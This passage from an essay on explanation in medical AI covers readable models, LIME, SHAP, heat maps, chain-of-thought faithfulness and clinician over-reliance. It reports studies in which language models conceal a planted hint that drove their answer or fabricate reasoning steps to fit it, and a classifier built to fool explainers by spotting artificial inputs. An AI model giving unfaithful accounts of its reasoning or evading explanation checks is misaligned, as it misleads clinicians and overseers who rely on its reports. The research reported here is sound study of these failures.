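|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves for single facts | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves for single facts and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
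| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model matched or beat the opaque ones on both tasks, while logistic regression did worst on both. A developer who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that readable models are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues were promoting the method that did well, and they did not include a new neural network, so their results call for some caution. But on this set of pneumonia patients, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the best readable model.

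Other evidence supports the same conclusion for data in tables, such as ages, diagnoses and laboratory results. A 2019 systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, cited in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (2026), found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction. Outside medicine, Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, reviewed predictions of human behaviour and found that complex algorithms were not consistently more accurate than simple rules of thumb. For example, the complex algorithms did worse at predicting election results.

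Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine readable methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes on a total of 216 real datasets. They compared these methods only with one another, so their results don't measure the gap between readable and opaque models, though they describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes such as sepsis, no readable method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would be. A developer therefore has to try several, and a study that compares an opaque model with only one readable method may exaggerate how much worse readable models predict. Trying several takes time because some readable methods are much slower to train.

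In other cases, readable models perform worse than opaque ones. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares two new models for predicting which hospital patients will fall. The opaque model performed better, but the readable one was still a substantial improvement on the hospital's existing tool. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network that matched opaque models on some datasets and performed slightly worse on others. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends traditional readable models as the first choice in high-stakes clinical settings that require transparency, but warns against them where risk depends on complex interactions between many factors.

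Image models are even harder to interpret. A curve for age means something to a doctor, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray does not, so listing what each input contributes does not make the fracture model readable. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, who report that researchers have built interpretable constraints into image networks without a significant loss of accuracy. How much a doctor learns from such a network depends on whether she can tell what it responded to in the image.

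Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can be as accurate. Proving that no such model exists is too much to ask, but a developer can reasonably be expected to try several good methods of building one and publish the results. London's charge of lethal prejudice does not apply to this rule, because the rule never requires a hospital to accept a less accurate model. The sepsis tool works mainly from vital signs and laboratory results, the kind of data on which interpretable models do well. If its developer has never tried one, the hospital has no reason to believe that the tool's accuracy depends on its opacity.

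## Whether explanation methods show how an output was reached

A developer who keeps an opaque model can still add a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that the model or a separate method produces afterward. The nurse's screen might show "fast breathing +4, normal blood pressure −2" beside a sepsis risk of 14%. The explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the 14%. Even a faithful explanation supports the score only if it shows that the model predicts sepsis in a sensible way. If it showed that the model relied on the brand of thermometer, the nurse would have reason to trust the score less.

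### How the methods work

A points score needs no separate explanation. A card might give two points for a fever, two for fast breathing, three for low blood pressure and one for being over 75. An 80-year-old with a fever and fast breathing scores five, and a table on the back of the card puts the risk at 14%. If a nurse finds that the fever was a typing error, she can take off two points and look up the new risk. The list of points is always a faithful explanation of the score because it is the calculation itself. The hospital still has to show that the card is calibrated to justify believing the 14%.

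#### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates an opaque model in the neighbourhood of one patient:

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the patient.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the model's outputs.
5. It presents the weights in that formula as the explanation.

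In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) is the copy's closeness to the patient, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

LIME's result depends on how large the neighbourhood is. Suppose the sepsis model gives 4% when a patient's lactate, a blood measure that often rises in sepsis, is below 2, and 14% when it is above 2. This patient's lactate is 2.6. If LIME varies it only between 2.2 and 3.0, every copy gets 14% and lactate gets no weight. If LIME varies it between 1 and 4, lactate gets a large weight. Both explanations fit the model over the range they cover, but only the second would show the nurse that the score depends on the blood test. A LIME explanation could justify belief in an output only if it fit the model closely over the range of changes that matter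 to the decision.

The altered copies can also describe people who could not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that judged real defendants by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever a record looked artificial, and LIME's explanations mostly cited the harmless rule. They designed the classifier to deceive, so their result doesn't show how often LIME misdescribes an ordinary medical model.

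#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses them to give each fact about a patient a share of the difference between that patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. The calculation adds the facts one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each fact's changes over every possible order.

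In the ward with equal numbers of old and young patients, with and without a fever, the average risk is 13%. A model that uses both age and fever predicts a 10% risk for an old patient without a fever. Someone who knew only that the patient was old would expect the model to predict 20%, and someone who knew only that the patient had no fever would expect 6%.

| Order | Contribution of being old | Contribution of having no fever |
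|---|---|---|
| Age first | 20 − 13 = +7 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Fever first | 10 − 6 = +4 | 6 − 13 = −7 |
| Average | +5.5 | −8.5 |

The contributions add up to −3, the difference between 13% and 10%. But the +5.5 is easy to misread. If the recorded age was wrong and the patient was young, the prediction would fall by 8 points, from 10% to 2%, rather than by the 5.5 points a reader might expect.

The calculation also needs a rule for filling in the facts it treats as unknown, and different rules give different answers when facts tend to occur together. Suppose a model uses only fever, predicting 20% for patients who have one and 6% for those who don't, and that 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones have a fever. If the calculation fills in a missing fact from patients of the same age, an old patient with a fever gets +2.1 points for age, although the model doesn't use age. Filling in the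 fact from all patients correctly gives age zero. But in a model with many inputs, the second rule creates improbable combinations that nobody has tested the model on, such as a newborn's weight with an adult's blood pressure. A Shapley explanation can therefore support belief in an output only if the user knows which rule and which average it uses, and has reason to think that the credited facts predict the disease.

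#### Heat maps

Heat maps explain the output of an image model by colouring the parts of the image that affected it most. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, weights the response of each pattern detector in a late layer of the network by that detector's effect on the output, then adds up the weighted responses at each location in the image.

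Suppose the fracture model reports a break and the map shows a red patch over the wrist. To justify belief in the break, the map would have to show that the model used this region, what it detected there, and that this is a sign of a fracture. At best, a map shows which region the model used, and some maps don't show even that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers. The maps from some methods hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the networks had learned. Another method, Grad-CAM, passed this test.

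### The early criticism

Rudin argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary. To illustrate the limits of heat maps, she showed that the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted much the same pixels in a photograph of a husky.

Two articles in 2021 applied similar arguments to medicine. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam discussed a heat map for a chest X-ray that a model had classified as showing pneumonia. The bright region contained an opaque patch of lung, but a doctor could not tell whether the model had responded to that patch, to the outline of the heart, or to a texture produced by the X-ray machine. They recommended relying on thorough validation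 instead. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues objected that the usual explanation comes from a second model fitted to the first one's outputs, and so gives users only an appearance of understanding.

Durán and Jongsma had made a related objection, that an outside explainer only moves the opacity from the model to the explainer. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) endorse it in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The objection misplaces the problem for LIME, whose own procedure is short and public. The user doesn't know how well LIME's formula fits the opaque model near a particular patient, and that has to be tested. Rudin's argument proves that an explanation errs somewhere, but whether it errs about the patient in front of the doctor also has to be tested.

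Pierce and colleagues add that nobody can understand an explanation whose terms are unclear. For example, a list of contributions might include "acute kidney injury", but a review they cite found 44 different definitions of that condition in the models built to predict it. Most of those models ignored urine output, the most informative part of the standard definition. An explanation could describe such a model accurately and still mislead a kidney specialist.

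### The written reasoning of language models

A language model can explain its answer in sentences. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and many recent models are trained to do this without being asked. These steps read like a colleague's reasoning, so doctors may find them easier to accept than a list of weights.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out what such a text must satisfy to be faithful:

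- *Causal relevance:* changing a step would change the answer.
- *Causal dependence:* the answer rests on the stated steps and not on an unstated motive.
- *Completeness:* the text includes every important cause of the answer.
- *Soundness:* the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

Soundness shouldn't be a requirement for faithfulness, because a faithful report of bad reasoning would include the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues partly concede this by calling soundness "not a strict requirement". But a doctor who wants grounds for believing the answer does need sound reasoning, along with true premises. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses the other requirements as a path from the question through the written reasoning to the answer, with no route that bypasses the reasoning.

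#### Tests on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and the models answered between 86% and 92% of them correctly. In one experiment, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

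They take this as a sign that the stated steps often don't drive the answers. It is weak evidence, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who honestly cited five signs of appendicitis would probably give the same answer if someone crossed one out. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives the wrong impression by adding that removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The overall accuracy of all three models fell slightly. Deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

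A second experiment is more convincing. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

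The hint caused most of these answers, so an explanation that omits it leaves out the main cause. A model might reasonably treat the hint as information from the user, but the omission would still mislead a reader. The equivalent in a hospital might be a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis. If the model adopted that diagnosis and justified it only by the patient's symptoms, the doctor would think she had an independent second opinion.

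In a third experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three examples in which the correct answer was always option B, and the models did not then favour B. Barez and colleagues describe earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which a similar trick cut the accuracy of older models by as much as 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned the trick.

Training can also make models mention hints more often. Barez and colleagues report a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. In a different test, R1 acknowledged an injected answer only about 39% of the time, so these rates depend heavily on the test. All of these models are at least a year old, and their rates may not hold for current ones, so a hospital would have to test the version it uses.

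#### When the reasoning does some of the work

Some researchers reply that a model needs to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, which makes the text part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may be more faithful on such problems. This is a good reason not to generalise from the licensing questions, which were fairly easy for the models. However, adding meaningless dots can also improve performance on some tasks, apparently because the extra text lets the model do more computation. So a model's need to write out text doesn't show that it uses the text's meaning.

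Medical researchers have often taken for granted that a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it is a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought methods, and checked the classifications by hand in high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the reasoning being faithful.

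### What research on model internals adds

Researchers can check whether a stated step matches the computation by examining the computation directly. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. Attribution graphs trace which internal features contributed to an output and which other features they acted through.

Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with something like a memorised table. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. In another case, where the question included a hint that the answer was 4, the model wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up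 an intermediate value to fit.

The hint experiments give evidence only about the influence of one input, while these methods also give evidence about how the model reached its output. They aren't yet practical for a hospital. According to Barez and colleagues, the detailed methods need a great deal of computing power, scale poorly to the largest models and produce results that even experts find hard to interpret. Methods that need less computing power can detect that a model represents certain information, but not whether it used that information. Researchers have also trained language models with most of their connections removed, which makes the remaining circuits easier to trace, but such models need to be much larger to perform as well as ordinary ones.

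### Inaccurate accounts that still explain

A defender of explanation methods can point out that science uses many false but useful simplifications. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. This isn't true of any real gas, but the law still explains why a sealed tin bursts in a fire. Will Fleisher argued in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a simplified account of an opaque model can give understanding in the same way. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not report every internal computation, as long as it works as an idealised causal model of the important ones.

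This is a good answer to Rudin's point that explanations must be wrong somewhere. But the gas law works because the details it leaves out make little difference to the pressure in the tin, and because physicists know that it fails at very high pressures. A LIME formula can meet the same standard if someone measures how well it fits the model and where it fits poorly. An explanation that omits the hint fails this standard because the hint changed the diagnosis.

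### What explanations do to clinicians' judgements

Even a faithful explanation helps clinicians only if they can use it to tell good outputs from bad ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

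Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but the maps did not undo the harm. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected participants to notice.

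Heat maps add little when clinicians already see a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

#### Explanations in words

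Written reasoning has had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

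Spitzer and colleagues' figures don't support their suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. Better advice may account for some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with it and 75% without it. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant among cases where the format didn't affect whether the model was right.

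Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone and then to reconsider after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician who had answered correctly then saw a wrong answer from the model. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

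These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supportive citations. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support for a different one. Still, the pattern fits what *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the white box paradox, in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust incorrect advice.

#### Over-reliance without explanations

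Clinicians follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the study doesn't measure how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

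Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

A warning about the particular case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95%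 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gives the physician evidence about whether the advice is correct, without explaining how ChatGPT reached it. That evidence is closer to what she needs when deciding whether to follow the advice. But the trial didn't compare the traffic light with an explanation, and the warning would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

Over-reliance may be less common in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where specialists' notes on patients a chatbot had already assessed were statistically indistinguishable from notes on other patients. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the specialists responded when the chatbot was wrong.

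### Explanations for developers and at the bedside

Developers have more use for imperfect explanations, because they can test each one as a hypothesis. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, deliberately trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

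A developer who suspects that the classifier is relying on snow can test it on pictures of huskies in snow. If the explanation was wrong, she has lost only a few hours. She can also compare explanations across thousands of cases, which makes a repeated oddity much easier to notice. Jabbour's participants saw only three biased predictions each, had a patient to diagnose and could not run the model again. An engineer looking for the bias might have noticed it at once from the same heat maps.

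Explanations could still help in patient care if clinicians could test them too. A list of contributions might lead Mary's doctor to the false entry about Mary's genes. If the software let the doctor correct that entry and rerun the model, she could see whether it still ranked surgery first, without having to trust the list.

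## Reasons that show a recommendation is right for this patient

Suppose Mary's doctor deletes the false gene entry and reruns the network, and it still ranks surgery first. Mary now knows that the ranking didn't depend on that mistake, but she may not see why surgery would be better for her than the hormone treatment she would prefer. Whether surgery would be better depends on what each treatment would do and what she cares about, and a complete account of the network's computation might include neither.

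### What causes a decision and what makes it correct

Philosophers distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count for or against the act. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe John, who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This is his motivating reason. But there is a strong normative reason against donating, since his blood could endanger other people and his own doctor could test him instead.

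Babic and colleagues think we should ask for normative reasons when an algorithm makes a decision. They compare this to an appeal, in which a judge examines the reasons the trial judge gave and doesn't speculate about the trial judge's real motives. If an algorithm puts a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should explain to him why his place is fair, and might cite his need, the likelihood of a successful transplant and his expected years of life. A list of the inputs that lowered his score can't replace this explanation. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody understands how it works. But they concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal court, so what caused a decision is sometimes relevant.

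Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, apply the distinction to the choice of treatment. They hold that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that the patient should be able to understand why it fits. They say a tool has *justifiability* to the extent that it helps people understand why its recommendation is correct, regardless of how the tool reached it.

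Muralidharan and colleagues argue that reliability cannot take the place of this understanding. Imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, tells her that he knows what she cares about, and chooses her treatment without discussing it. He is right, and she has good grounds to believe that he is. They still find his conduct authoritarian, because he has made a decision that belongs to her. The example shows that doctors owe patients more than a justified belief, but it doesn't clearly show that they owe them reasons. If the doctor had asked her to trust him and then let her decide, much of the objection would disappear, and some patients would gladly take his word. A patient should get reasons if she wants them, but she can sensibly decline them.

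### A second model that argues for the recommendation

Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate what they want with an imagined system called Justifiable AI. A black box recommends a treatment, and a second model, probably a language model, writes one or more arguments for the treatment and lists the values they depend on. The doctor checks the medical claims, and the patient checks whether she shares those values. The arguments don't have to describe what the black box computed, so the evidence that language models often misreport how they reached an answer is not in itself an objection to this system.

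In one example, a patient named Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live to see her granddaughter's birth in six months. The black box is designed to maximize quality-adjusted life years, a measure that gives less weight to time spent in poor health, and it recommends palliative care. The second model outputs an argument that chemotherapy would add only six months, with a moderately lower quality of life. This argument helps Alice even though the recommendation is wrong for her, because it shows her which assumption she rejects. She would accept the discomfort to be at the birth, so she chooses chemotherapy.

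Two of the three have since gone further, arguing that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary because it is at least as good for every purpose people want transparency to serve. The purposes they consider are fair procedure, planning, challenging decisions and trust.

The main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy the meals he shares with his community. Palliative care therefore suits him better, though he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The tool recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group, which happens to correlate with preferences and side effects like his.

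Susan knows that the tool is more reliable than she is. She rechecks her reasoning and finds no fault, because she has overlooked how much food matters to Dave, although she typed his background into the notes herself. If she saw a faithful explanation, she would learn that his ethnicity had counted towards palliative care. She might well distrust the recommendation as a result, and Dave might end up with the wrong treatment. An argument based on how much food matters to Dave would show her what she had missed.

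### Weighing reasons against a better track record

A critic might reply that only reliability justifies following a recommendation and that the reasons add nothing. Suppose tool A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while tool B is right 80% of the time and gives them. The critic would say that the doctor should follow A when the two disagree. Defenders of justifiability answer that it depends on B's reasons, because they may show that this is one of the rare cases in which A is wrong.

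If the tools answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, A is right and B wrong on 1,980 of them (99% × 20%), while B is right and A wrong on 80 (1% × 80%). A is therefore right in 96% of their disagreements, so a doctor who knows nothing else should follow A.

Suppose B's reasons sometimes include a defeater, such as an allergy that makes A's answer unsafe. B gives a defeater in 40 of the 80 cases where A is wrong and, because it has misread the notes, in 20 of the 1,980 cases where A is right. B is therefore about 50 times more likely to give a defeater when A is wrong (50% compared with 1%). Among the 60 cases where B gives a defeater, A is right in only 20, or 33%, so the doctor should follow B.

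More generally, suppose B's reasons are *L* times as likely to look convincing when A is wrong as when A is right. After a disagreement, the odds that A is right are 24.75 to 1 (1,980 divided by 80), and convincing reasons from B reduce them to 24.75 / *L* to 1.

| *L* | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 50 | 33% |

If B's reasons are equally persuasive whether A is right or wrong, *L* is 1 and they should not change the doctor's judgment. Suppose they convince her in 70% of disagreements, both when A is right and when it is wrong, and she then follows B. She loses 1,386 correct answers and gains 56, so her accuracy falls from 99% to about 86%. If she instead follows B only in the 60 cases with a defeater, her accuracy rises to 99.2%. Because A is already right 99% of the time, B's reasons can raise her accuracy by at most one percentage point but can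 lower it by much more.

A reliabilist can accept this, because following A unless B's reasons reveal a defeater is also a process, and it is more reliable than using either tool alone. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the view that reliability is what justifies belief, but it shows that reasons can contribute to reliability.

### Reasons that persuade when they are bogus

The main objection to Justifiable AI is that the second model generates an argument whether or not the recommendation is correct, and people may believe a fluent argument even when it is bogus. Its defenders make three replies.

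They first say that a genuine justification has force even if people are bad at telling it from a bogus one. This is true, just as a valid proof supports a theorem even if the reader can't follow it. But a doctor can use only the reasons she can tell from bogus ones, so the value of *L* depends on her ability to tell them apart, however good the best arguments are.

The second reply is that a tool can be both reliable and justifiable, which leaves fewer wrong outputs to defend. This is a good answer to the view that a hospital must choose between A and B, because the hospital could give A a second model too. But A is wrong only 100 times in 10,000. If doctors rejected 2% of its 9,900 correct answers because the accompanying argument looked weak, they would introduce 198 errors, more than the 100 they could remove by catching all of A's mistakes.

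Third, people are better at finding errors in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one themselves, which is why science has peer review. The defenders add that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and they cite evidence that language models make up more when asked to defend falsehoods. But the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

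Dave's case shows why a mistake can be hard to spot. Suppose the black box had wrongly recommended chemotherapy. The second model could have written that chemotherapy might give him several more years, that its side effects are usually moderate, and that most patients accept them. Each statement could be true, and the argument would fail only because it leaves out what food means to Dave. Susan had already checked this same argument without noticing the omission.

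One safeguard would be to have the second model write the best case for each treatment. Susan could then see the argument about food whichever treatment the black box recommended, and compare it with the argument for the other treatment. A hospital would still have to test whether doctors choose better this way.

Babic, Savulescu and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications. They argue that facts alone cannot determine which moral principle to adopt, and that a model trained on public opinion would learn what most people believe is right, which has at times included slavery. These are good reasons not to let a model decide how to allocate scarce kidneys. They are weaker in Alice's case, because the model only lists the values that would support a treatment, and Alice decides whether she holds them.

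### Whether it still matters how the output arose

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want a system to report the reasons it relied on, not "confabulations". In their example, a personnel manager, Herbert, counts an applicant, April, among his top three, but the hiring system leaves her off its list of three. The system may have done so because it is biased against Black women, or because it detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgement. Baum and colleagues conclude that he can't bear full moral responsibility for it. *Critical Engagement* similarly claims that doctors can improve their judgement by assessing a model's reasons as they would a colleague's.

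Justifiable AI would not solve Herbert's problem. A second model that hadn't learned the pattern in past employees' careers could not identify it for him, and it could generate a plausible argument for rejecting April even if her race was the real cause of the recommendation. Dave's case is different because the decisive fact was already in his notes, where a second model could find it without any information about what the black box had done. When a black box has found a pattern that nobody is aware of, people have to examine the black box to learn what the pattern is.

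Even a truthful report of what caused a recommendation may not show that it is right for the patient. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient who learns from LIME that a tool recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton. He can't tell whether badminton indicates something about his health or is an accident of the training data, so he might reject the recommendation as absurd even though palliative care is better for him. Herbert could be equally puzzled by a report that listed April's hobbies. He could investigate them, but he couldn't decide whom to hire from the report alone.

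There is also a dispute about whether a doctor who relies on an opaque system knows that its output is true. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that she may not, even if the output is true and she has evidence that the system is reliable, because her belief could too easily have been false. Philosophers call such a belief *unsafe*. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock also has an unsafe belief, since the reading would have been wrong a few minutes later.

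Reasons can make such a belief safer if the doctor bases her belief on them. If Susan sees that palliative care suits Dave because of what food means to him, her belief no longer depends on whether ethnicity was a good proxy. But if the argument also relies on chemotherapy giving him only a 10% chance of living two more years, and that figure comes from the black box alone, her belief is no safer than the figure. How the model produced an output still matters when a doctor can't check the facts another way.

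### The patient as a judge of reasons

One alternative to giving patients reasons is to ask for their preferences beforehand and feed them into the model. Muralidharan and colleagues support limited use of this approach, called value-flexible AI, but doubt that it can be enough. A questionnaire covering every preference that might matter would be too long to fill in, and a patient's answers could change suddenly if she learned that her daughter was pregnant. A patient who reads an argument for a treatment has an easier task, because she only has to react to its assumptions.

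Alice can do this only if someone tells her what the assumptions are. Kiener (2020) argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks* that doctors must sometimes warn patients that an AI system's implicit assumptions may not match their situation. Otherwise the patient's consent may not be valid. This duty applies even where no second model exists, and a doctor could meet part of it by telling Alice that the tool counts quality-adjusted years and does not take her granddaughter into account.

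*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* gives patients a larger part. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, it describes them as "fellow workers" who reason with the doctor and don't merely supply preferences. Even without medical training, a patient can ask why the doctor agrees with the tool. The doctor then has to state reasons, which might reduce the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. Patients can also supply evidence. If a program flags a patient as likely to misuse opioids, the doctor should treat what she says about her pain as information about her condition and not dismiss it because the score is high.

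It is uncertain how much patients' questions would help. The article cites research showing that people reason more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know what kind. It also reports that attempts to reduce automation bias by making users more accountable have had little success. Its proposal relies on the hope that a patient in the room will have more effect than those attempts did, which a hospital could test.

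Another worry is that sick people would have to do too much. The article replies that a patient who takes part in the reasoning does not become liable for the result. This does not address the effort involved, and someone with three weeks to live may prefer to spend the time on other things. Doctors should therefore invite patients to examine the reasons, but those who decline should still receive good care.

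### What a person needs to challenge a decision

Sometimes a person needs reasons to show that a decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. "Revoked" here includes milder remedies, such as a review or a correction. The article distinguishes contestability from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better decision next time. A job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview has recourse, but she hasn't learned whether the rejection was a mistake.

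How much information she needs depends on what it has to achieve. A *triggering standard* requires enough evidence of a serious possible error to start a review, and an *overturn standard* requires enough to reverse the decision. The article adopts the triggering standard. It then asks whether people can meet it with counterfactual explanations, which state how a different input would have changed the output. An example is "you would have received the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". It discusses one real case and two invented ones:

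| Person | Decision | What would support a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Behm (real) | Employers rejected him for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. | A better test score would have got him an interview. He also needs evidence that the score reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder had not affected his past work. |
| Yaojun | A model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. | The prediction would change if he ate meat. He also needs to know that his blood disorder, thalassaemia, tends to cause too much iron, so the usual link between vegan diets and fatigue doesn't apply to him. |
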